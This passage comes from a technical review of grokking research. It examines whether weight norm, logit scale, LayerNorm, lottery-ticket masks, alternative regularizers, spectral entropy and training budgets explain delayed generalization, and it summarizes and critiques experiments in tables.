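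Truong separated the two by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature τ before computing the loss. Because τ is not a weight, dividing by it changes the logits without changing the weight norm. The next table gives the results for p = 59. The logit scale is the average length of the logit vector after division by τ, measured when the network generalized.

| ρ | τ | Logit scale | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
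|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% made generalization 3.4 times slower, and a high enough temperature removed the whole slowdown. By interpolation, a network at ρ = 1.15 with the original logit scale would need about 5,200 steps to generalize. Truong calculates that restoring the logit scale eliminates 83% of the extra steps, and 89% for p = 97. The slowdown falls from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, or to 1.3 for p = 97.

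For p = 59, the time to fit the training data stayed at 175 to 200 steps as the temperature changed, so the temperature affected almost only the delay before generalization.

Truong measured the logit scale at the moment of generalization, which is a weakness because that measurement depends on how training went. A check based only on the settings avoids this problem. If the logits grow with the cube of the norm, a temperature of 1.15³, or about 1.5, should cancel the effect of a 15% larger norm. At τ = 1.5, networks with the larger norm took 28% longer than the baseline for p = 59 and 23% longer for p = 97. By this measure also, larger logits explain most of the slowdown.

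Truong also tried every combination of four norms and three temperatures at both moduli. The logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to generalize, and adding the norm accounted for only another 1–2%. But the norm still had a small effect. Six pairs of settings had logit scales within about 1% of each other and norms about 10% apart. In every pair, the networks with the larger norm took 13–18% longer to generalize.

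A lower effective learning rate could explain part of this remainder. The natural next experiment would correct for both the logit scale and the effective learning rate, for example by setting τ = 1.52 and η = 0.00115 at ρ = 1.15. In an exactly homogeneous network, ignoring Adam's small epsilon, these two changes would reproduce training at ρ = 1.00 step for step, for the same reason as in Vysogorets and colleagues' analysis of scaled initial weights. The norm would therefore have no other effect. Truong's network is only approximately homogeneous, so the experiment would measure how much of the delay these two effects leave unexplained.

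Changing the temperature doesn't isolate softmax saturation, which is Truong's explanation for why larger logits cause a delay. A temperature of τ is equivalent to an output scale of 1/τ, so raising the temperature also makes training less lazy, and the result fits the lazy-to-rich explanation too. Singh and colleagues found the opposite, that a smaller output scale slowed generalization at a constant learning rate. In their transformer, however, the norm could change, and weight decay opposed the larger weights that a smaller output scale requires, an effect that clamping the norm removes.

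Small gradients probably don't explain the whole delay. A saturated softmax produces very small gradients, but if small steps were the main obstacle, a higher learning rate should remove most of the delay. At ρ = 1.15, raising the learning rate η eightfold made generalization only 1.7 times faster. Larger logits also change how much each example contributes to the gradient, because an example's influence falls roughly exponentially with its margin. Training may then concentrate on a few difficult examples instead of the pattern that all the examples share. Truong did not test this possibility.

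The effect of the norm is weaker with squared error. A 15% larger norm made generalization 1.9 times slower for p = 59 and 1.7 times slower for p = 97. The targets fix the size of the outputs, so the logit scale hardly changed. Truong does not identify what caused the slowdown. Lazier training is a good candidate, since larger weights make the outputs more sensitive to small relative changes in the weights even when the targets stay the same.

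*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) supports the role of large logits at much higher norms. In one set of runs, an added training signal raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When 15 networks followed the same norm path using ordinary cross-entropy training without the added signal, their logits grew to around 10,000 and none generalized in the time allowed.

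### Layer normalization as a limit on norm effects

If the weight norm delays generalization mainly by enlarging the logits, clamping the norm of weights before a LayerNorm should have much less effect, because LayerNorm resets the scale of the activations.

Truong and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers. Without LayerNorm, the delay law was steeper than in the fully connected network, with an exponent about twice as large. The median number of steps rose from 718 at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at ρ = 1.00 and 73,966 at ρ = 1.15. With LayerNorm, they clamped one group of weights at a time. Holding the output weights above their usual norm directly enlarges the logits, but even this delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two.

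The placement of LayerNorm also matters. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* used a transformer with LayerNorm before its internal layers but not before the output. LayerNorm reduced the median time to generalize from about 20,000 epochs to 6,250. Clamping the total norm still sped up generalization, and clamping only the output weights helped just as much. This fits the explanation based on logits, because nothing standardized the signal just before the output.

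Truong's temperature test gave a less clear result on a transformer without LayerNorm. At ρ = 1.15, raising τ from 1 to 1.7 reduced the median time to generalize from 16,112 steps to 3,462, so something other than the norm controls much of the delay. But the measured logit scale did not rise with the delay. It was 208 in the baseline networks, which generalized after 1,238 steps, and 165 in the slower networks with the higher norm. Truong attributes this to erratic growth of the logits and does not calculate how much of the delay the logits explain. The close match between logit scale and delay therefore holds only for the fully connected network.

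In a network with LayerNorm, the norm may mainly change the effective learning rate. This would help reconcile the two groups' conclusions, since Lyle and colleagues' late-trigger experiment used LayerNorm and the steep delay laws come from networks without it. The freeze test doesn't fit easily into this division, because its transformer also had LayerNorm, yet none of the networks with a frozen norm generalized. The frozen norm was about twice the usual value, which could have enlarged the logits through the output layer or slowed the rotation of the other weights. Repeating the test with a higher learning rate, or with a temperature, could separate these effects.

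### Bounding the signals instead of the weights

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) limited the size of a transformer's residual stream (its running internal vector) and logits without constraining its weight norm. The network rescales the residual stream to length 1 after each layer. The logit for each answer is 10 times the cosine of the angle between this vector and that answer's weight vector, so it lies between −10 and 10.

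Yildirim trained the network on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with ten seeds for each setting. The table gives the mean number of epochs to generalize.

| Network | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LayerNorm, λ = 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Bounded signals, λ = 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Bounded signals, λ = 0 | 2,480 | 820 |

In the bounded networks, training and test accuracy rose together. The result at λ = 0 shows that weight decay is unnecessary when the architecture limits the signals and logits directly, which suggests that decay helps ordinary networks partly by limiting the same quantities. At the higher learning rate, decay even slowed the bounded network. Yildirim suggests that shrinking the weights of a nearly scale-invariant network raises its effective learning rate until training becomes unstable.

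The experiment does not show whether bounded logits or bounded internal signals caused the speedup. Limiting only the length of the output weight vectors did not remove the delay, but the network could still enlarge its logits by lengthening the residual stream. Keeping the residual stream at length 1 while varying the factor of 10 would help separate the two explanations.

The same design failed on the task of combining permutations of five objects. Eight of ten ordinary LayerNorm networks generalized, after about 40,000 epochs on average, but none of the 20 bounded networks did so within 100,000, although all 20 fitted the training data. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it suits the structure of the task, as a sphere suits the circular Fourier solution. That would also explain why limiting the logits does not always eliminate delayed generalization. But Yildirim reports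 the bounded networks at only one learning rate for this comparison, and they might have generalized in a longer run.

Yildirim also removed the delay on modular addition without bounding anything, by fixing attention in a LayerNorm transformer to weight all input positions equally. All ten networks generalized without a long plateau. These runs also used a different averaging constant in Adam, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, the result fits Lyle and colleagues' explanation for why their rescaled LayerNorm networks failed, because uniform attention cannot concentrate on too few positions.

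## Keeping the norm equal and changing something else

The clamp experiments changed the weight norm and kept most other things fixed. The experiments in this section keep the norm equal and change something else. If the delay still changes, the norm alone doesn't determine it. This is a modest conclusion, because the amount of training data also affects the delay. Some of these experiments test the stronger objections that generalization doesn't need a small or falling norm, or that the L2 norm (the ordinary weight norm used so far) is the wrong measure of a network's simplicity.

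### A sparse subnetwork and its dense control

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. They trained a fully connected network on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 67 until it generalized. They then deleted the 60% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the surviving weights to their original random values, and retrained this subnetwork, which they call a grokked ticket.

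The ticket's test accuracy rose at about the time the dense network was still only fitting its training data. By epoch 2,000, the ticket's input weights had the periodic pattern of the Fourier solution. The dense network's weights still looked random then but were periodic by epoch 30,000. Tickets also shortened the delay in a transformer and on sparse parity, polynomial regression and MNIST.

Because a ticket has fewer weights, it also has a smaller norm. To test whether this explains its speed, Minegishi and colleagues multiplied all the initial weights w₀ of a dense network by

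r = ‖w₀ ⊙ m‖ / ‖w₀‖,

where the mask m is 1 for each weight the ticket keeps and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. One control matched the ticket's L2 norm and another its L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the surviving weights had typical initial sizes, these controls started with weights at about 63% and 40% of their usual size. Both generalized much later than the ticket.

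The L2 control's initial outputs were probably also about the same size as the ticket's. Deleting 60% of the weights at random multiplies the signal at each layer by about √0.4, or 0.63, and so does scaling all the weights down to the same L2 norm. The initial logit scale is therefore unlikely to explain the ticket's advantage.

However, the control matched only the starting norm, which hardly affected the delay in the clamp study by Truong and colleagues. In the ticket experiment, the L2 norms of all the networks fell as test accuracy rose and ended at similar values. The ticket therefore seems to have reached a low norm sooner than its controls, so the weight-norm explanation could still account for its speed. The experiment shows that the starting norm alone does not determine the delay, but it does not show that a low norm is unnecessary. Clamping the ticket and its controls to the same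 norm throughout training would be a better test.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared the ticket with equally sparse networks, pruned at random or by three methods that choose the weights before training. None generalized faster than the unpruned network, so the speedup depends on which weights remain, not just on how many.

### Whether the ticket carries the answer

The mask comes from a network that has already generalized, so it may contain much of the solution. Tickets taken before epoch 25,000 did not generalize fully, and they generalized better the higher the dense network's test accuracy was when they were taken. The grokked tickets' masks also had periodic patterns, which the masks from the other pruning methods lacked.

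A mask specifying which 40% of this network's roughly 115,000 weights to keep can hold about 112,000 bits of information, while listing the answers to all 1,327 test pairs would take only about 8,000. The dense network learned from the training pairs, so the mask need not contain those answers directly, but it can encode the rule. The delay then occurred in the earlier run that produced the mask. The ticket experiment is good evidence that a network finds a useful arrangement of connections during the delay, but it doesn't explain why the search takes so long, and the weight norm could still control its length.

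In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had only memorized its data, froze its weights, and used training to choose which ones to delete, so they did not need a mask from a finished network. The table compares the resulting test accuracy with that of ordinary weight decay.

| Treatment of the memorizing network | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
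| Weight decay, weights trained | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning only, weights frozen | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Pruning and weight decay | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Pruning alone recovered most of the general solution without adjusting any surviving weight. But deleting weights also lowers the norm, and this experiment had no norm-matched control. They also found that a ticket with 81% of its weights deleted generalized without weight decay, and concluded that weight decay serves to find the structure and is redundant afterward. This result has the same problem, because such a ticket starts at roughly 44% of the usual norm, which could also explain why it no longer needs decay.

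The total norm also may not reflect important changes within a network. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found in *A Tale of Two Circuits* that when a network groks sparse parity, a small group of neurons comes to determine its predictions. The norm of these neurons grows, but the total norm may rise or fall depending on how the rest of the network changes.

### Fixing where attention goes

In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) separately controlled the norm and the attention of a one-layer transformer that does addition modulo 113. The transformer gives its answer at the equals sign, so attention has to bring both input numbers to that position. The researchers held the norm of the feedforward weights fixed and forced attention either onto the two numbers or onto the other symbols.

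With attention on the other symbols, test accuracy stayed at chance even when the norm was suitable. A suitable norm is therefore not sufficient, but this result is expected under any explanation of grokking, because the network received no information about the numbers it had to add. The opposite case is more informative, and it supports a role for the norm. With attention on the right numbers but no control of the norm, the network generalized only partly. It needed both controls to generalize fully.

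Hidajat and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of gradient. They prove that if the other weights stay bounded, the gradient reaching attention shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the training loss. Once the feedforward layers have memorized the data, attention almost stops learning which tokens to weight until weight decay erodes the memorized solution. To shorten the delay, they added a penalty that pulled attention toward the two numbers. The delay fell roughly in inverse proportion to the penalty's strength, down to a minimum.

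They also compared this penalty with transferring a lottery ticket to a new network. A network with random feedforward weights and the attention penalty generalized at least as fast as one with the ticket. In a transformer, much of a ticket's benefit may therefore come from directing attention to the right positions. This can't explain why tickets from fully connected networks help, since those networks have no attention. Like a mask, the penalty also gives the network part of the answer.

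### Penalties other than weight decay

Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced the L2 penalty with other measures of simplicity. The L1 norm favors solutions in which many weights are zero. The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, favors matrices of low rank. In each case, the network minimizes

training loss + β h(w),

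where h is the chosen measure and β is the strength of the penalty.

They prove that when β is small and the loss meets a condition near the initial weights, training goes through the same two phases that Boursier and colleagues described for the L2 penalty. After the network fits its data, the penalty takes on the order of 1/(ηβ) more steps to bring h close to its smallest value among solutions that fit. If that solution generalizes, the result is grokking.

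A fully connected network trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97 grokked with each of the three penalties, and the delay grew as ηβ fell. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose for part of the time after memorization without harming test accuracy. Grokking therefore does not require a steadily falling L2 norm, as some runs with no penalty had already shown.

Modular addition can't show which measure matters, because all three penalties may favor the Fourier solution, which uses only a few frequencies. Sparse recovery, the task of finding a few nonzero coefficients from fewer measurements than there are coefficients, distinguishes the measures. For example, suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0) and the only measurement is 2a₁ + a₂ = 2.

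| Solution that fits the measurement | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true coefficients | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 |

Minimizing the L1 norm gives the true coefficients, while minimizing the L2 norm gives the wrong ones.

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and recovered the true coefficients much later. At their settings of η = 0.1 and β = 0.00001, the penalty moves a coefficient by 0.000001 per step, so removing an unwanted value of 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps.

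With weight decay and large initial weights, the error in recovering the true coefficients also dropped late and suddenly, but it leveled off far from zero. Thirty random measurements constrain only 30 of the 100 directions, so the solution with the smallest L2 norm misses about 70% of the true vector's squared length on average. In this task, a small L2 norm is not enough for the model to generalize, and the L2 norm is the wrong measure.

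The right measure also depends on the task. When a model was trained to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 of its entries, it generalized late with a nuclear-norm penalty. An L1 penalty produced no grokking on such problems unless the matrix was extremely sparse.

### Depth in place of a penalty

Added depth can favor simple solutions without any explicit penalty. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues replaced each coefficient a in the sparse recovery task with a product of several trainable factors. The model can still represent only the same linear functions, but it learns them differently. With two equal factors, a = uv and u = v, gradient flow gives

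da/dt = −2a · ∂L/∂a.

A coefficient therefore changes in proportion to its own size. If all the coefficients start small, those with the most support in the data grow first, while the others stay near zero. This produces a sparse solution without a penalty, which the single-factor model can't do. Extra factors lowered the error and shortened the delay between fitting and generalizing, although training took longer overall. Depending on the setup, depth can make late generalization possible or shorten the delay.

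Depth also changes the effect of weight decay. When the product uv must equal a, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2|a|, so an L2 penalty on the two factors acts as an L1 penalty on the coefficient a. This helps explain why large initial weights and weak weight decay produced successful grokking in the deeper model but not in the single-factor one. It also means that the failure of the L2 norm in the single-factor model does not carry over to deep networks, where a small L2 norm may correspond to a sparse solution.

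These results broaden the weight-norm explanation from small weights to whatever kind of simplicity suits the task. Much of the explanation still holds, because a weak pressure toward simplicity still determines how long generalization is delayed. But the broader version is harder to test. If researchers choose the measure of simplicity after seeing which one decreased, no result could contradict the explanation, so they need to choose it in advance from the structure of the task, as in sparse recovery. The circuit efficiency explanation may need the same extension, because it measures efficiency using the L2 norm.

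### Mixing representations while matching the norm

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose that generalization depends on how a network's internal features are spread out. They take the vector just before the output layer for many examples and compute the covariance matrix. If p_k is the share of the total variance along the k-th of d principal directions, the normalized spectral entropy is

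H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln d.

H equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along a single one. In a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at generalization. With d = 128, these values correspond to variance spread evenly over 44 and 19 directions. H began to fall sharply about 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 99%, while the weight norm rose and then leveled off.

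They also claim that H crossed 0.609 before generalization in every run. This can't be right if H fell steadily, as they report, because 0.609 is the average value at generalization and individual runs generalized at values up to 0.654.

Truong and colleagues tested whether the fall in entropy matters by replacing each example's final vector with a mixture of 90% of that vector and 10% of another example's. In further runs, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in the unmixed runs.

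| Condition | Runs that generalized | Mean steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with matched norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The norm-matched control shows that mixing did not delay generalization only by changing the total norm. Networks with the same norm path took about 8,300 more steps on average to generalize, so the norm alone does not determine the delay. The difference is probably an underjestimate, because the average leaves out the two runs that had not generalized after 50,000 steps.

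The control changes more than entropy, though. Mixing adds features from an example that usually has a different answer, which makes the task harder and changes the gradients. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects could explain the delay.

Mixing also has almost no direct effect on entropy. If the paired examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares p_k do not change. Any difference in entropy must therefore arise through training, and could be a result of slower learning rather than its cause.

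The norm may also have mattered, since matching it while keeping the mixing added about 3,200 steps to the mean. This increase could be due to chance, because the groups had different numbers of seeds, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the norm.

Low entropy is not sufficient for generalization either. In a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41, H fell to 0.15, but the network did not generalize within 80,000 steps. The study attributes this to the architecture, but fully connected networks did generalize on the same task in the clamp study, which has the same lead author. Some other difference in the setup may therefore be responsible.

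Entropy still predicted the remaining time to generalization much better than the norm did in these transformers. Its distance from 0.609 accounted for about half of the variance, compared with 7% for the norm. This correlational evidence suggests that the total norm is not the most informative measure in this setup. Entropy also fell as the features aligned with the Fourier solution (an average correlation of −0.82), so it may only be a sign that this solution is forming.

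### Resetting attention heads

Verma's experiment in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* compares a change in structure with a change in norm, but it provides little evidence about the delay. Verma trained a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer on addition modulo 97. In one group, Verma reset two of the eight heads to random values. In another, Verma clipped the weight norm at the same point in training, and a third group continued unchanged. Each group had ten seeds at each of two weight decay strengths, for a total of 60 runs.

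Resetting the heads made them differ less later on in how widely they spread their attention. Clipping the norm had no significant effect on these differences. Verma concludes that they depend on the structure of the heads, not the size of the weights. The direct comparison of resetting and clipping was clear only at the stronger of the two weight decay settings.

Every run in the analysis generalized, and resetting the heads did not significantly change when that happened. Verma intervened when the differences between heads peaked, which in these networks typically happens after generalization, so there may have been little delay left to change. The clipping was also a single adjustment in a network with LayerNorm, where the clamp study's results suggest it would have little effect. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the claims that the norm is sufficient, that it is necessary, or that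 it is the measure that matters for the delay. To test the delay, an experimenter would have to reset the heads soon after memorization and hold the norm equal from then on.

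## What each intervention changes at once, and which claims remain correlational

Every intervention on grokking changes several quantities at once, so a change in the delay is rarely evidence for a single cause. In the table, "target" marks the quantity an experiment was designed to control. Three rows have no target because those experiments were aimed at slingshots or at the balance between circuits. Net regularization is the total pressure toward small or simple solutions, including any from training itself. Most side effects are inferred from the update rules, because few experiments measured all five quantities.

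| Intervention | Norm | Logit scale | Effective learning rate | Laziness | Net regularization | Result counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the initial weights | Up at first (target) | Up at first | Down | Up | Same λ, more norm to remove | No explanation clearly |
| Strengthen weight decay | Down | Down | Up | Probably down | Up (target) | Slingshots as the sole cause |
| Remove weight decay | Usually up | Up with cross-entropy | Usually down | Uncertain | Only implicit effects left (target) | Falling norm as a general requirement; circuit efficiency without implicit regularization |
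| Lower the output scale | Same at first | Down at first | Up under the 1/α² rule | Down (target) | Up under that rule with AdamW | Norm alone, in squared-error runs |
| Raise Adam's epsilon | Grows more slowly | Grows more slowly | Down late in training | Uncertain | Uncertain | No explanation clearly |
| Replace Adam by gradient descent | Path changes | Path changes | Far lower once gradients are tiny | Uncertain | Loses Adam's implicit bias | Slingshots as a general requirement |
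| Shrink the dataset after generalization | Can fall | Can change | Rises if the norm falls | Uncertain | Same λ, fewer examples to fit | Low norm as a sure sign of generalization |
| Clamp the norm high | Up (target) | Up | Down | Up | Uniform decay canceled | A required norm threshold; effective learning rate alone |
| Match the norm, change something else | Equal, sometimes only at first (target) | Can differ | Similar | Can differ | Depends on the experiment | Norm as the only cause |

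### One setting that moves several quantities

Enlarging the initial weights and clamping the norm high change the first four quantities in the table in the same directions. If both interventions lengthen the delay, we still can't tell which of the four is responsible. The size of the effect can be more informative. For example, the effective learning rate changed far too little to explain the clamp results.

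Correcting for one side effect can introduce another, as the 1/α² rule does under AdamW. The effective learning rate and laziness may be impossible to separate fully, because larger steps relative to the weights are part of what makes training less lazy.

### Training budgets that turn delay into failure

Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, treats a run that has not generalized by the end of training as a censored observation, meaning only that its delay exceeds the training budget. Ootani trained transformers of three sizes on arithmetic tables with about 100 entries. With weight decay λ = 0.01, 10 of 12 networks with 12,000 parameters generalized within 15,000 epochs, but only 1 of 12 with 50 million parameters did. At λ = 0.1 and 0.3, every network generalized. Ootani suggests that training ended before the remaining low-decay runs could generalize.

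The same problem affects *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, by Manir and Rupa, which reports a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay outside which networks don't grok. The table shows their results for a network with four hidden layers and a budget of 400,000 steps. The last column uses the 1/λ law to extrapolate from the delay at λ = 0.001.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay | Delay predicted by the 1/λ law |
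|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | – |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 50,700 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 253,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 507,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | 2,530,000 |

The lower edge of the range falls about where the predicted delay exceeds the training budget, so it probably reflects the length of training. The upper edge is more likely to be real. At λ = 0.002, the networks did not fit the training data in 60,000 steps, although fitting it normally took about 2,000.

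Leaving failed runs out of an average can reverse a comparison. Manir and Rupa's mean delays exclude one failed run out of five for a network with two hidden layers and two out of five for a residual network with eight. The means are 72,000 steps for the shallow network and 33,333 for the deep one, which suggests that the deep one grokked faster. If the failures count as delays longer than the training budget, the medians are 32,000 steps for the shallow network and 48,000 for the deep one.

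Longer training does not make every network generalize. Ootani also studied a task in which the two input numbers use conflicting codes. None of the 12 largest networks generalized within 15,000 epochs, and training three times as long produced only one success in 12. This is better evidence of a real obstacle than the original failures were, although the networks might still generalize with even more training.

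### Results carried over to another loss or optimizer

The same value of λ can mean very different things under different optimizers. Manir and Rupa found the best value to be 0.001 for their fully connected network and 5 for their transformer, and concluded that the transformer needed 5,000 times stronger decay. But they trained the first with gradient descent and a momentum of 0.9, and the second with AdamW. In the usual implementation of gradient descent, momentum amplifies the penalty tenfold, so the shrinkage per step is

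0.03 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.0003 for the fully connected network

0.001 × 5 = 0.005 for the transformer.

By this measure, the transformer's decay was about 17 times stronger, not 5,000 times.

Changing the loss can also change which explanation a result counts against. The squared-error runs that grokked without slingshots don't show what role slingshots play under cross-entropy. The norm clamp has a large effect under cross-entropy, but this effect does not carry over to squared error.

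Even in the same kind of network, the effect of weight decay can depend on whether the network was pretrained. An earlier study of Ootani's smallest transformers, which used pretraining, had found that intermediate weight decay worked best. When Ootani trained them from scratch over the same range of λ, performance no longer declined at strong decay. Ootani concludes that the pattern came from the earlier training setup and is not a general law.

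### Similar norms at the moment of generalization

Truong and colleagues found that freely trained networks of one kind generalized at norms that varied by only 1–2% for a given task and weight decay. For addition modulo 59, the norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. At λ = 3, it was about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to generalize changed sevenfold. This consistency seems to support the causal claim that reaching a critical norm triggers generalization.

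But the norm at generalization did change with other settings. It fell from about 63 to 49 as the weight decay λ rose from 0.3 to 3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus grew from 29 to 97. A balance between the loss gradient and weight decay could produce this pattern without any trigger. In AdamW, the learning rate η multiplies both, so the norm at which they balance should depend on λ but not on η.

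Testing for a threshold requires clamping the norm. In this network, clamping gave evidence against a threshold, because the network generalized at norms both above and below the supposed critical value.

Manir and Rupa make a similar threshold claim without that test. They recorded the root-mean-square weight, which is the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of parameters. It averaged 0.0219 at generalization across five networks of width 512, with a spread of 14.5%. They conclude that width sets the threshold.

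Two of those networks were transformers that differed only in weight decay. The one with λ = 1 generalized at 0.0254, 59% higher than the 0.0160 for the one with λ = 5, so width alone does not determine the value. The measure also does not reflect differences in network size. Judging by their layer sizes, the transformers have about 3.25 million parameters and the fully connected networks about 1.15 million. Measured by the ordinary weight norm, the five values range from about 23 to 46, with a spread of about 28%.

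The timing is also hard to explain by a slow decline of the weight norm to a threshold. Weight decay alone would have brought the transformer with λ = 1 from its initial norm to its norm at generalization in about 1,600 steps, but the delay was 58,000 steps. For a fully connected network with ReLU units, the corresponding numbers are about 15,000 and 180,000. The norm probably stayed near a plateau for most of the delay, where the loss gradient opposed further decay.

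Manir and Rupa also compare ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function. The two networks generalized at nearly the same weight norm, but the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. They attribute this to its norm falling more slowly, but the GELU network had twice the weight decay. With equal weight decay, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long. Each configuration also had only one run, and Ootani reports that changing only the floating-point environment changed whether a network grokked for 16–19% of seeds, while the overall success rate stayed about the same.

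The missing intervention is to hold the norm of these networks fixed at each of several levels. In the transformers, the norm of the output weights may be a better target than the total norm. When Truong and colleagues trained a transformer with LayerNorm on different fractions of the data, the total norm at generalization varied by 15–17%, but the norm of the output weights varied by only 3–5%.

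### Fourier features and the falling norm

In Truong and colleagues' networks, the norm peaked around step 340 and then fell, while periodic structure in the embeddings strengthened. The timing doesn't establish whether the falling norm caused the Fourier features to form or the reverse, and Nanda and colleagues' measurements left the same question open. Truong and colleagues describe the link as temporal only, since they did not intervene on the features. A direct test would promote or block the features while keeping the norm on the same path.

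*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) changed the features directly by replacing the random initial embeddings with a matrix whose rows are shifted copies of one another. On modular addition with p = 97, grokking began in about half as many epochs at each of three training-set sizes. Useful initial structure can therefore shorten the delay, but the new embeddings may also have affected how the weight norm changed during training.

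In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe added a training signal that pulled together the internal representations of chosen groups of examples. The table shows how many runs generalized within 50,000 epochs.

| Training condition | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|
| No added signal | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same a − b | 14 of 15 |
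| Random groups of matching sizes | 0 of 20 |
| No added signal, norm path copied from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

The a − b groups are wrong for the task, but representing them requires the same periodic features. Howe concludes that the delay is the time a network needs to form suitable features. The results show that the content of the signal matters at high norms. But the network can fit the signal for random groups only by memorizing them, so the extra memorization may have caused the failures with random groups. Even with the correct groups, networks generalized less reliably than they did under ordinary training, and at two of three signal strengths the typical run was slower.

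The experiment also does not show that features alone control the delay. When Howe clamped the norm at a low value without adding any signal, generalization was a median of 8.6 times faster. In the follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, all five runs that combined a clamp with a signal based on a + b = b + a generalized, with a 17-fold speedup. The clamp could account for much of that speedup.

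### Slingshots and jumps in test accuracy

The jumps in test accuracy that accompany slingshots are the main evidence for the claim that slingshots cause generalization. Thilak and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using several learning rates and training-set sizes. The best test accuracy usually came after slingshots began, though in some settings it came before. Later checkpoints had also received more training, which could have improved their accuracy even without slingshots.

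Manir and Rupa attribute the wide variation in their transformers' grokking delays to slingshots, but they don't identify any slingshots in those runs. Differences between random seeds could produce the same variation.

Barron and colleagues' corrected gradient is the missing intervention because it removes the spikes without changing Adam. Their results make it unlikely that spikes help in general, but don't settle whether spikes help networks in which nothing else controls the norm.

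### Compression before and after generalization

Singh and colleagues varied the placement of LayerNorm and the strength of weight decay in transformers. In both cases, the transformers that generalized sooner also developed more compressible features sooner, with compression measured partly by the fall in effective rank. This correlation does not establish that compression causes generalization, because faster learning could produce both.

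*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports that the effective rank of the embedding matrix kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after fully connected networks had generalized. The effective rank at generalization was three to five times its final value. The final low rank therefore can't have triggered generalization in those networks, though the compression before generalization might have contributed.

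The timing also depends on the architecture. About 87% of the total compression came before generalization in a transformer without LayerNorm, but only 25% did when Truong added LayerNorm and changed nothing else. The order of events depends partly on what researchers measure. For example, one measure of how well the parts of the Fourier solution work together reached its final level about 1,700 steps before generalization.

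A causal test would prevent compression during the delay, or force it to happen early, while keeping the norm and logit scale on their usual paths. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes a similar test by Han and colleagues. Networks still generalized when Han and colleagues suppressed neural collapse, in which all examples of a class converge on the same internal representation, so neural collapse is not necessary for grokking. Preventing flat solutions, whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly, delayed generalization and in some settings created a delay where there had been none.
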